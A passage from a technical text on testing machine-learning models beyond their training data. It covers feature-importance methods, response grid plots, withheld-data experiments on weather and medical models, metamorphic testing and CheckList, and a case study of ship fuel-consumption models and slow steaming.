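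For a linear model, the paper derives how the scores relate. Take an input with a variance of 1 and a coefficient of $\beta$, and let $R^2$ be the share of its variance that the other inputs can predict. The expected rise in mean squared error is approximately

| Test | Rise in error | With a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the column | $2\beta^2$ | $2\beta^2$ |
| Draw from the conditional distribution | $2\beta^2(1-R^2)$ | $0.38\beta^2$ |
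| Delete the column and retrain | $\beta^2(1-R^2)$ | $0.19\beta^2$ |

Conditional sampling and retraining always rank the inputs of a linear model in the same order. In simulations with random forests and neural networks, their rankings also matched, apart from random variation.

Both methods understate the importance of inputs that duplicate each other. If a tester deletes one of the two sensors, the new model uses the other, so each sensor appears worthless even though deleting both would lose 21% of the variance. The paper's most reliable check is to delete pairs of inputs together and retrain, which requires many more training runs (20 inputs form 190 pairs). Retraining also shows only whether the data contain a substitute for the input, and the deployed model may not be using that substitute.

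### Leaving the data on purpose

The remedies keep test inputs close to the training data, but a scenario test is usually meant to show what happens away from it. Suppose the sensor for $x_3$ fails and returns 0. A model that learned $x_2^2$ will still predict correctly, but in a model that learned $x_2x_3$ or $x_3^2$, the whole term will become zero. Conditional sampling gives both sensors an importance of zero in all three models, so it doesn't reveal this problem. To find it, the tester has to create the same kind of "impossible" pair that makes a partial dependence curve unreliable.

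Tunkiel and colleagues, by contrast, consider it unproductive to check unrealistic inputs because the model is not valid for them. This makes sense in their own study of a neural network that predicts the inclination of an oil well during drilling, with 643 inputs, 100 outputs and 1,300 samples. From every sample, they moved each input slightly up and slightly down. The roughly 1.7 million runs took just over an hour and produced, for each input, a distribution of local sensitivities across real drilling conditions.

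Sobol indices with $N=1{,}000$ would have needed fewer runs, about 645,000. The better reason to start from real samples is that many of the inputs are successive readings along the well, which change smoothly with depth, and drawing each one independently would make them jump at random. Changing a single reading in a real sample still creates a small spike, but the method also allows groups of inputs to be changed together.

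This design is sound for finding out what drives the predictions during normal drilling. It reveals little about what the network would predict for a well unlike any in the data, which needs a separate test. A single average over both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, as in partial dependence, is not a proper way to study either question.

ICE curves can show where a model is extrapolating if the tester marks each example's recorded value on its curve, as Goldstein and colleagues suggest. They trained a neural network to predict the ratings of about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. On average, the predicted rating rose with pH. For many low-alcohol wines it first fell and then rose, but none of these wines had a recorded pH in the rising part of the curve. That part was an extrapolation, probably carried over from the stronger wines. It still shows a tester what the model would predict for low-alcohol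 wines with a high pH, even though no data support those predictions.

It also helps to change inputs in ways that could really happen. In a heatwave, the temperature rises and so does the load of any large customer with air conditioning, so a demand forecast for 41°C that uses those customers' load from a mild day is a poor test. In *Causal dependence plots*, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen draw curves in which a change to one input also changes the inputs it affects. The tester has to know or assume those effects. A broken sensor changes one reading and leaves the rest alone, so changing one input at a time is realistic for that scenario.

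Response grid plots cover unfamiliar combinations of inputs most thoroughly. Barton (2026), in *Response Grid Plots for Model-Agnostic Explainable AI*, runs the model on every combination of a few values for each input and draws each output as a disc whose area represents the output's size. Three inputs form a cube of discs. For more inputs, a smaller cube replaces each disc, so one picture can show up to nine inputs without averaging. The worked example has three inputs with three values each, which takes 27 runs, and the plot shows the output changing with $x_2$ along some edges of the cube but not along its middle. Barton also simulates a virus using four inputs with three values each, which takes 81 runs. The plot shows that vaccination greatly reduces infections when the virus is highly infectious and makes little difference otherwise.

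Each added input multiplies the number of runs, and the plot soon becomes crowded. Barton considers nine inputs impractical if more than two of them have more than two values. For models with dozens of inputs, the tester has to choose a handful first, perhaps by Morris screening.

Barton also applied the plot to a neural network trained on 986 records of medical insurance premiums. The first grid had five ages, four heights, four weights, four numbers of past operations and two settings each for blood pressure and transplants, for a total of 1,280 combinations. The network predicted negative premiums for some young people with a transplant and several operations. The data contained only one 18-year-old with a transplant, and the youngest person with several operations was 49. Each value in the grid was within its recorded range, so a range check would have accepted all of these combinations.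 An earlier analysis of the same data, which measured how age and operations jointly contributed to the predictions, had not drawn attention to the negative premiums.

Barton then measured the distance from each grid point to its three nearest records. The combinations with negative premiums were only slightly further from the data than the others, and Barton calls the comparison inconclusive. A distance threshold strict enough to reject these combinations might also have rejected many with ordinary premiums.

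## Withholding part of the data to imitate an unseen situation

Invented scenarios have no recorded outcomes to check a model's responses against. To test a model on an unfamiliar situation with known outcomes, the tester can remove all examples of one kind of situation from the training data, retrain the model on the rest, and score it on the removed examples.

Suppose the training data for the electricity-demand model include days of up to 34°C. The tester removes every day above 30°C, retrains the model on the cooler days and compares its forecasts for the hot days with the recorded demand. If the forecasts are 2% too low at 31°C and 9% too low at 34°C, the operator has some idea of how the model trained on all the data might perform at 38°C.

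A random split does not test how a model behaves in an unseen situation. Suppose ten years of data contain a single heatwave of ten days, and the tester puts a random 20% of all days in the test set. On average, two of the heatwave days go into the test set and eight stay in training. The chance that all ten go into the test set is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. The held-out score therefore measures how well the model predicts a heatwave day after training on other days of the same heatwave. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) rejected a random split in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* because both parts can contain similarly extreme storms.

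### Choosing what to withhold

| Withheld | What it imitates | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| The highest or lowest values of an input | A value beyond anything on record | The other inputs may stay within their usual ranges |
| A combination, such as hot public holidays | Familiar conditions that coincide for the first time | There may be few test cases |
| The latest period | Use after the training data ends | The period may contain nothing unusual |
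| A site, such as a hospital | Installation somewhere new | One site may be unusually easy or hard |
| A category, such as a species | A new kind of customer, product or animal | Some categories closely resemble those left in |

It is usually better to choose the withheld cases by their inputs than by their outcomes. Demand varies unpredictably between equally hot days. The days with the highest demand are mostly days when this variation pushed it up, so even a perfect model would underestimate demand on those days.

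**Ends of a range.** The tester can sort the examples by one input, train on the lowest 80% and test on the rest, then repeat this from the other end. Aguilar and colleagues ran a severe version of this test on several types of model, using noisy data that followed $y=x^2$. They trained the models on inputs between 1 and 2 and tested them on inputs between 2 and 10. On the test inputs, a linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2%, compared with 28.3% for the forecasting model TimesFM, 85.1% for a neural network and 85.4% for TabPFN, a network pretrained to handle small tables. Inside the training range, the regression, the neural network and TabPFN were all within 1.3% of the truth, so a tester who checked only that range would have had no reason to prefer the regression.

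Withholding even a narrow strip at the edge of the data can help an engineer choose between models. Suppose two candidate curves differ by $\varepsilon$ on average inside the range and move apart at a rate of at least $r$ beyond it. Their root-mean-square difference over a strip of width $\delta$ is then at least $r\delta/\sqrt3$, which reaches $\varepsilon$ when $\delta=\sqrt3\,\varepsilon/r$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $r=0.5$, a strip 0.035 wide is enough. Aguilar and colleagues tried this in 300 trials with data from a sine curve, choosing each time between a periodic model, two polynomials and the untransformed input. Selecting by error on the strip gave the periodic model every time. Selecting by cross-validation inside the range gave it in 81.3% of the trials and a polynomial in the others.

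The standard example of withholding a site is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue photographs from five hospitals. Aguilar and colleagues used it for their tumour test, in which the AUC fell to 0.754 at a new hospital. They trained the network five times from different random starting points, and the AUC at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 0.059 across the five runs. A tester who trained it only once could have reported 0.70 or 0.81. After they converted the photographs to one set of stain colours, the standard deviation of the AUC fell to 0.001. The conversion also reduced the distance between the new hospital's colours and the training colours from 3.0 standard deviations to 0.4, which suggests that colour was the main obstacle. Another hospital might differ in its patients or its scanners, so it is worth withholding each hospital in turn.

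Aguilar and colleagues also trained small networks on nine chromosomes of baker's yeast to recognise protein-coding DNA. The tests included five other organisms. One standard network had an AUC of 0.745 on baker's yeast, 0.823 on fission yeast and 0.459 on the tuberculosis bacterium, which is worse than guessing. A tester who had withheld only fission yeast would have concluded that the network works well on new species. When the researchers built features of the genetic code into the network, its AUC on the five other organisms ranged from 0.750 to 0.960.

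### A weather model trained without strong storms

The most thorough test of this kind concerns tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons). *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an AI weather model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. The study used FourCastNet, a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in produces a forecast for several days. The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

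The lower the air pressure at a storm's centre, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues removed every training sample in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This excluded roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the usual five-point scale. They also removed the two time steps before each such sample, because part of the training involves predicting two steps ahead. In total they discarded 25% of the data. Because a network might do worse just from having less data, they trained a control version with the same amount removed at random but all the strong storms kept. They also trained two versions that each excluded the strong storms of only one ocean basin.

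| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random 25%, with no strong storms among it | About the same |
| All strong tropical storms | Storms hardly strengthen past 980 hPa |
| Strong storms in the Western Pacific | Pacific storms strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic | Atlantic storms strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |

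They trained each version five times from random starting points, making 25 networks. The test cases were the 20 storms between 2018 and 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, roughly equivalent to Category 5. For each storm they ran every network from 51 slightly different starting conditions, so each version produced 5,100 forecasts. They ran one such set starting the day before the storm passed 988 hPa and another starting the day after.

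When forecasts began before that point, the networks trained without strong storms had some skill for the first day. Then, as the real storms passed 988 hPa, the forecast storms almost stopped strengthening. When forecasts began after that point, the networks predicted that the storms would weaken towards pressures found in the training data. No forecast reached the lowest pressures that occurred, and the few that reached 970 hPa did so only because the simulation had become unstable. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day, every forecast from these networks began with the storm weakening. Over five days they predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, with nothing to warn a forecaster that they were wrong. The control networks did not have this problem, so the cause was not a lack of data in general.

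The usual scores would not have revealed the problem. The networks trained without strong storms did as well as the others on global weather, on Category 1 and 2 storms, and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms. A range check on pressure would also have missed it, because their training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm.

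The networks trained without one basin's strong storms show that a network can learn from similar storms elsewhere. According to the study's *Supporting Information* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), 13 of the 20 test storms were in the Western Pacific and four in the North Atlantic. The Pacific test is harder because about half of the removed strong-storm samples came from that basin, compared with only about 9% from the Atlantic. The networks trained without strong Pacific storms still predicted that all 13 would strengthen, and on three of them they did about as well as the networks trained on everything. They did worse on the other ten, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. Since the inputs implicitly include location, these networks could instead have learned that Pacific storms never get very strong.

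Sun and colleagues also checked whether the networks reproduced a physical law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the inward pull of the pressure difference in a cyclone approximately balances the outward forces from its rotation and the Earth's. Neither the networks trained on all the data nor those trained without strong storms reproduced this balance within about 200 km of the centre. The better forecasts of the networks trained on all the data therefore do not seem to come from reproducing this law more accurately. The simpler explanation is that their training data included storms of similar strength.

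FourCastNet was the only model in the experiment, and newer models are more accurate. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to the newer models because those models learn in much the same way, but describe this as speculation.

### Rain in Dubai and Houston

In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the 33 mm maximum in the training data for that area. Two newer AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that the training data contained many similar storms in other regions with as much rain or more, so the models may not have needed to extrapolate. The paper distinguishes extrapolation (learning from weaker events in the same place) from "translocation" (learning from equally strong events elsewhere).

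Because retraining GraphCast from scratch would have been very expensive, the researchers continued training the existing model on altered data, in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. The forecast for Dubai fell to slightly more than 30 mm, although the model still predicted the winds and pressures well and its global accuracy barely changed.

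This is weaker evidence than the cyclone experiment, because the altered data still contained the severe storms but with false rainfall totals, which taught the network that such storms produce at most 30 mm. The result shows that what GraphCast learns about other regions affects its forecasts for Dubai, but not that it would have failed if it had never seen a heavier storm.

Sun and colleagues also looked at five rainstorms of this type with 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included a storm with 126 mm. They attribute part of the underestimate to neural networks' tendency to blur fine detail. A model can therefore underestimate an extreme event for reasons other than the event's absence from training, so a withheld-data test needs a comparison with a model trained on all the data.

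Tsao and colleagues got a more favourable result with StormGen, a model that generates complete rainstorms from their first few hours. They withheld the 96 storm records around Houston with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, and then used StormGen to generate 32 versions of each. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the versions were within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak. However, StormGen was instructed to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict whether a storm will become extreme. The test was also easier than one using storms stronger than any in the training data, because a combination of duration and peak can be new even if the training data contains similar values of each.

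### Record-breaking weather and hurricane seasons

Researchers can also test existing models on events that happened after the training data ended. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines cases from 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for their location and month. For 2020 alone, the researchers found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately. They compared three leading AI models with HRES, a single high-resolution run of the European weather centre's physics-based model. The AI models were mostly more accurate overall, but HRES was more accurate on the records at almost all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the record.

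Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that this comparison is unfair because an AI model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 35°C or 41°C. The AI model predicts 38°C, which is below the record, while a single physics-based run predicts a new record half of the time.

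This explains why the AI models predicted too few records, but it does not fully explain their larger errors. On a day that reaches 41°C, the average is wrong by 3°C. A run that produced one of the two outcomes at random would be wrong by either 0 or 6°C, giving a larger root-mean-square error of 4.2°C. HRES therefore probably had some other advantage on record days, perhaps its finer grid.

Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Of the heat records in 2022, 39% to 45% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for two AI ensembles. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9% to 16%, removing most of the difference on this measure, although the AI ensembles still had better overall scores for extremes. The AI ensembles also did better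 when the researchers judged forecasts against weather stations, but the results against ERA5 were mixed. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) likewise reports that AI models have higher potential accuracy on records than physics-based ones.

A local record may be ordinary weather somewhere else, so these results could reflect learning from other regions. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and suggest investigating them by removing extreme events from the training data and retraining.

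AI looks even better in operational hurricane forecasts. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in September that Google DeepMind's storm-path forecasts were up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's at five days. DeepMind's intensity forecasts were only about as good as the Hurricane Center's. The European centre's AI model had vastly underestimated intensity until its developers introduced a correction in August.

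These results do not contradict the cyclone experiment, because the operational models had strong storms in their training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepMind trained its cyclone model on global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. For each test year, DeepMind retrained the model on all the data up to the end of the previous year. This imitates forecasting the next season well, because most of its storms will resemble some earlier storm, but it does not test the model on a storm stronger than any on record.

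FourCastNet could forecast the paths of Category 5 storms better than their intensity, without having seen any strong storms, because large-scale winds largely determine a cyclone's path and such winds are common in the training data. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found a similar pattern in two operational AI models. The better of the two gave more accurate probabilities for a storm's location than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but both tended to underestimate peak winds. In Alet and colleagues' tests, DeepMind's cyclone model had a lower average intensity error than a specialised physics-based model, which suggests that good examples of intense storms can correct much of this weakness. These results don't show how the model would forecast a storm more extreme than any of its examples.

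### Limits of the method

The retrained model differs from the one people will use. FourCastNet's usual version was trained on Category 5 storms and does not stall at 988 hPa. The experiment gives some reason to expect that this version would stall near the strongest storms in its own training data, but not that it would make the same error there. A tester can check whether the error follows a stable pattern by retraining the model with different boundaries. If the demand model's error varies with distance past the boundary in the same way when the training data stop at 28°C, 30°C and 32°C, the tester has more reason to expect a similar error from the deployed model beyond 34°C. If the pattern changes with the boundary, the tester has little basis for a prediction.

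Retraining a small model takes minutes, but one FourCastNet network took about seven days on four specialised processors, so all 25 took about 700 processor-days. GraphCast takes much more computation to train than FourCastNet. Starting from the finished model would not have helped, because it had already been trained on the storms. A tester without the resources for full retraining can run the experiment on a smaller model of the same design, continue training on altered data as in the Dubai study, or use events from after the training data ended. The first option assumes that the larger model would behave in the same way, and the last requires a recent unusual event.

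The withheld cases also stop being a fair test once engineers use them to improve the model. Alet and colleagues made their design choices using data from 2022 and finalised them before testing on later years.

A tester can only withhold a situation that has already happened. Withholding the lockdown of spring 2020 can imitate another lockdown, but not a gas shortage that closes factories and leaves homes unheated. Even for lockdowns, thousands of hourly readings from one city cover only one event, and the next lockdown may affect demand differently.

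## Judging a response when the right answer is unknown

A tester can describe a gas shortage to the demand model and get a forecast, but has no correct figure to compare it with. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. The usual substitutes are a statement of how the output should change when the input changes, a benchmark model whose response the tester trusts, and a comparison with other models that are equally accurate. (Testers often have another language model grade answers written in prose.) All of them are better at exposing faults than at confirming that a response is right.

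### Expected relations

A program that computes sines should give the same result for $x$ and for $\pi-x$. A tester can check this relation without knowing the correct value, and if the two results differ, at least one of them is wrong. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed this method in 1998 and called it metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes its main economic advantage, which is that testers need to write a relation only once and can then use it to check millions of generated inputs without knowing any of the correct answers.

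For a model $f$ and two inputs $x$ and $x'$, an expected relation has the form

$$R_{\text{in}}(x,x')\;\Rightarrow\;R_{\text{out}}\left(f(x),f(x')\right).$$

In the heatwave expectation for the demand model, $x$ is a day at 30°C, $x'$ is the same day at 38°C, and $f(x')$ must be at least $1.05f(x)$. Other relations require the output to stay the same or to fall.

Take a credit model whose inputs include a customer's August payment and September bill. The tester expects that a larger payment should not raise the predicted probability of default, and allows a tolerance of 0.01. For each of 1,000 customers, the tester doubles the August payment and runs the model again. For 60 of them, the doubled payment would be more than the customer owed, so the tester drops those cases. Among the other 940, the prediction rises by more than 0.01 for 47. The failure rate is

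$$\lambda=\frac{\text{violations}}{\text{valid pairs}}=\frac{47}{940}=5\%.$$

Before reporting this, the tester should look at the 47 cases. The test raised the August payment but left the September bill unchanged. A customer who pays 2,000 more in August and still gets the same September bill must have spent another 2,000 on the card, which could be a sensible reason for a higher risk. Suppose the tester corrects the relation so that the September bill falls by the extra payment, and only 12 violations remain. The failure rate is then 1.3%, and the other 35 violations were false alarms caused by a mistaken expectation.

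A failure rate also depends on the tolerance and the customers tested, so a report should describe both. It should give the size of the violations too, since a rise of 0.011 matters much less than a rise of 0.3.

Passing this test is weak evidence that a model is correct. A model that gives every customer a 22% chance of default would pass it, along with every test that requires the output to stay the same. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing learned control policies, calls such relations necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A relation that requires a minimum change, like the 5% in the heatwave example, at least catches a model whose output never changes.

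### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into CheckList, a routine for testing language software. The tester draws up a grid with a row for each ability the task needs, such as handling negation or names, and fills it with up to three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels. The other two kinds don't need correct answers. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, such as replacing San Jose with Denver in a complaint about an airline. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a particular direction.

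Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on three commercial services that rate the sentiment of a text, and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, that had scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard held-out test. These are some of the failure rates, in percent:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a place name; sentiment should stay the same | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
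| Add a negative sentence; the score should not rise by more than 0.1 | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't"; should not be negative | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

The services date from 2019 and the numbers are out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. BERT passed every test with an added negative sentence but failed most of the tests where the negation came at the end, which a single accuracy score would not have shown. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

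A high failure rate still needs interpretation. BERT failed 94.6% of the tests that used short neutral sentences, such as a statement that a company is Australian. Its training set had only positive and negative labels, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of positive sentiment was between one third and two thirds. Nobody had trained the model to give neutral answers, so the failures reflect using it for the wrong task more than poor knowledge of vocabulary.

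### False alarms and missed errors

Some violations are not real errors. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran 561,267 tests of 36 relations on three language models, including a 2023 version of GPT-4. The average failure rate was 18%, and the rates for single relations ranged from 0% to 80%. They then examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real errors. They had picked three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, so the 62% is not an estimate of the share of real errors among all violations.

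Faulty rewrites caused the most false alarms. Under one relation, a spelling mistake should not change the answer, but the program that made the mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul", which few readers would recognise. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. A model asked how Charles I and Charles II were related might answer "son" for one version of the question and "successor" for the other. Both are right, but the test recorded a violation. Some relations also hold for one task but not for another. Replacing "great" with "superb" should not change the answer to a question, but it may reasonably raise a sentiment score.

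Language models can give different answers to the same input, so Cho and colleagues repeated each test that had produced a violation nine more times. Only 28% of the violations appeared in all ten runs. However, repetition is a poor way to remove false alarms. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 46% of those caused by a faulty rewrite recurred every time, compared with 21% of the genuine ones. This is because the faulty rewrite was the same in every run.

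The tests also missed most of the wrong answers. Cho and colleagues used datasets with known answers, so they could check whether the model's original answer was right. It was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and the relation still held in most of those (27% of all tests), usually because the model made a similar mistake on both versions. In another 11% of all tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, which often points to an error on the altered version that testing the original alone could not have found.

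Expectations based on physical laws also hold only under certain conditions. In *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) screen relations for neural networks that imitate fluid-flow simulations. They accept a relation only if it has a physical or software basis, its preconditions hold, the altered case has compatible boundaries and outputs, and the tolerance is larger than the measurement error. For a liquid flowing past a cylinder, as much fluid should leave any small region as enters it. They reject the same relation for fast airflow around a wing, because air can be compressed.

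One of Li and colleagues' networks had a typical error of about 2% per step but missed mirror symmetry by roughly a factor of ten. They report this as a stress result rather than a fault, since the conditions for exact symmetry held only approximately. The same network almost perfectly passed a second test, which checks that renumbering the grid points does not change the predictions. But when they planted ten faults, this test detected none of them, because each fault affected all numberings in the same way. Planting known faults is a good way to check whether a test that always passes can detect faults.

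### A benchmark model for ships

An expected relation usually specifies only the direction of a change, so the tester needs a benchmark model to judge its size. A recent example is a study of ships' fuel consumption by Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026), in *Modeling Shipping Emissions*. Regulators want to know how much fuel ships would save by sailing more slowly. Annual records show how much fuel ships burned, but not how much the same ships would have burned on the same voyages at 90% of their speed.

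Kasahara and colleagues combined hourly tracking data with the annual fuel totals that ships report to the European Union, for 2019 to 2021. They kept records whose tracked and reported distances agreed to within 500 nautical miles. This left 2,443 annual records for dry bulk carriers, which transport goods such as coal and ore, and 1,036 for container ships.

The benchmark is the engineering calculation the International Maritime Organization uses for its emissions inventories, in which the main engine's power rises with the cube of speed. A slower ship also takes longer, so the fuel for a fixed distance is proportional to $v^3\times\frac1v=v^2$. Sailing 10% slower would save 19% of the main engine's fuel, and 5% slower would save almost 10%.

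The full calculation gives smaller savings. Fuel per unit of power is proportional to $0.455w^2-0.710w+1.280$, where $w$ is the engine's load as a share of its rated power, and is lowest at a load of 78%. When a ship running at half its rated power slows by 10%, its load drops to 36% and it burns about 4% more fuel per unit of power. Its auxiliary engines and boilers also run 11% longer. If they account for 5% of the fuel, the ship saves about 14% in total. Slowing by 5% saves about 7%.

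Kasahara and colleagues compared this calculation with several kinds of estimated model. Regressions kept the engineering equation but estimated its coefficients, while hybrids added a machine-learned correction. The two classes furthest from the engineering calculation were pure machine-learning models, made from linear methods and ensembles of trees. One class copied a design the OECD had used for its shipping database, with average speed among its inputs. The other used inputs derived from the physics, including the result of the engineering calculation.

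The models were trained on data from 2019 and 2020 and tested on data from 2021. The engineering calculation overestimated total fuel by 6.5% for dry bulk carriers and 13.9% for container ships. Every estimated model was within a few percent of the actual total for the dry bulk carriers, with slightly larger errors for the container ships. Errors for individual ships can cancel out in a total, but the machine-learning models also had the smallest errors ship by ship, which made them the best models in the study by the usual standards.

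The harder tests gave mixed results. Kasahara and colleagues sorted the ships by size, distance travelled and speed, trained the models on three quarters of the records and predicted the remaining quarter. The tree-based models tended to overestimate the smallest ships and underestimate the largest. But the machine-learning models did considerably better than the models that kept the official speed relation when the withheld dry bulk carriers were the slowest or the fastest. They also trained the models on one type of ship and predicted the other. In that test, the engineering calculation with one or two adjusted parameters was within a few percent, while the machine-learning models did worst.

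Then they imposed the speed changes. They altered every ship's speed at sea by the same percentage, held distances fixed, recalculated every input that depends on speed and added up the predictions. The machine-learning models' predictions hardly moved, and some versions of the OECD's design even predicted that faster ships would burn less fuel. The results for dry bulk carriers were:

| Model | Error in total fuel for 2021 | Response to sailing 5% or 10% slower | Estimated net benefit of slowing down |
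|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering calculation | 6.5% too high | The benchmark | Positive |
| Regression with a constraint on engine efficiency | Within a few percent | Close to the benchmark | Positive |
| Regression without the constraint | Within a few percent | Much weaker | Negative |
| Machine learning with physics-based inputs | Within a few percent | Nearly flat | Negative |
| Machine learning on the OECD's design | Within a few percent | Practically none | Negative |

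The last column comes from a cost-benefit calculation that values fuel at $600 a tonne, carbon dioxide at $190 a tonne and cargo at $100 a tonne. Each day at sea costs 0.6% of the cargo's value. Burning a tonne of fuel emits 3.114 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so saving a tonne of fuel is worth about $1,190. For a ship with a capacity of 50,000 tonnes that burns 25 tonnes of fuel a day on a ten-day voyage, slowing down by 10% adds 1.1 days, which costs $33,000. Saving 14% of the fuel is worth $42,000, so slowing down pays. A model with a nearly flat response might predict a saving of 2%, worth $6,000, and slowing down would then appear to lose $27,000. The break-even saving is about 11%.

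Kasahara and colleagues draw no conclusion about speed policy from this, because they held routes, fleets and trade fixed and probably set the value of time too high for coal and ore. But the added time costs the same in every model, so the difference in sign comes entirely from the predicted fuel savings. A government that chose its model by the error in total fuel could easily have ended up with the opposite policy.

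### Why the response was flat

The models' flat response to speed could go unnoticed partly because getting the effect of speed wrong hardly worsens a model's score on the held-out test. A ship's annual fuel use depends mainly on its size and how far it sails. In the dry bulk training data, the standard deviation of distance is about two thirds of its mean, whereas ships' average speeds vary by only about 8%. This does not explain why the models learned a flat response.

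Extrapolation was probably not the main cause of the tree models' flat response, although these models do repeat their edge values outside the training range. Kasahara and colleagues tested this by replacing the reported fuel with the output of the engineering calculation and retraining the models, so that the correct response was known and the data had no measurement error. The linear models reproduced that response exactly. The tree models departed from it only towards the ends of the speed range, and gradient boosting departed the most. If extrapolation had been the main cause, the trees' response should have been just as flat in this experiment.

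The researchers also simulated errors with a standard deviation of 15% in each ship's assumed drag and engine data. When the errors were unrelated to speed, the models still recovered the benchmark response. When captains of inefficient ships sailed more slowly, to the extent that real fuel-price data suggest, nearly all the models still stayed close to the benchmark. Ocean currents also made almost no difference. The cause of most of the flattening remains unknown.

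Checking distance from the training data would not have given any warning. Kasahara and colleagues calculated Mahalanobis distances on each model's own inputs and counted how many altered records lay further out than 95% of the original ones. If an alteration made no difference, about 5% of the altered records would lie that far out.

| Speed change | Machine learning with physics-based inputs | Regression without the constraint | Regression with the constraint |
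|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 6% | 9% | 3% |
| −5% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| +5% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| +10% | 5% | 21% | 22% |

The distances were most reassuring for the machine-learning model, which had one of the worst responses, and most worrying for the constrained regression, which had one of the best. They also had little to do with the tree models' errors in the tests with withheld quarters. A ship sailing 10% slower than usual looks much like other ships in the data, whether or not the model has learned the effect of speed.

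### Building in the response

The hybrid models keep speed away from the machine-learned part. For one kind of hybrid, the prediction $\hat Y$ is

$$\log\hat Y=\log f_c(X_f)+g(X_g),$$

where $f_c$ is the engineering calculation, $X_f$ contains speed and the other physical inputs, and $g$ is a correction learned from inputs $X_g$ that exclude speed and everything derived from it. Suppose the calculation gives 1,000 tonnes for a ship and the correction multiplies this by 0.94, for a prediction of 940. If the ship slows down and the calculation falls to 860 tonnes, the prediction falls to 808. Both fall by 14%, whatever the correction has learned. When Kasahara and colleagues let the correction use speed after all, the response became weaker again.

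This came with some loss of accuracy in the totals. Hybrids built on the engineering calculation kept part of its overestimate, and no hybrid predicted total fuel better than its engineering part could alone. Two simpler models did well on both measures. One multiplies the engineering calculation by a single estimated number. The other is the constrained regression, which estimates the engine's efficiency curve but forces the curve to be level at 78% load, where the engineering model has its optimum.

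This design keeps the response of the engineering part, including any error in it. It also assumes that the correction stays valid at the new speed. That assumption fails if, for example, part of the correction reflects rough weather and slower ships spend more days in storms, which data from the old speeds cannot rule out.

### If the benchmark is wrong

The cube law is itself uncertain at some speeds. Adland, Cariou and Wolff (2020), in *Optimal ship speed and the cubic law revisited*, analysed the daily fuel reports of 16 oil tankers and found that the law held only near the ships' design speed. At the speeds the tankers actually sailed, fuel consumption could be substantially less sensitive to speed than the law predicts, which they say calls the benefits of sailing slowly into question.

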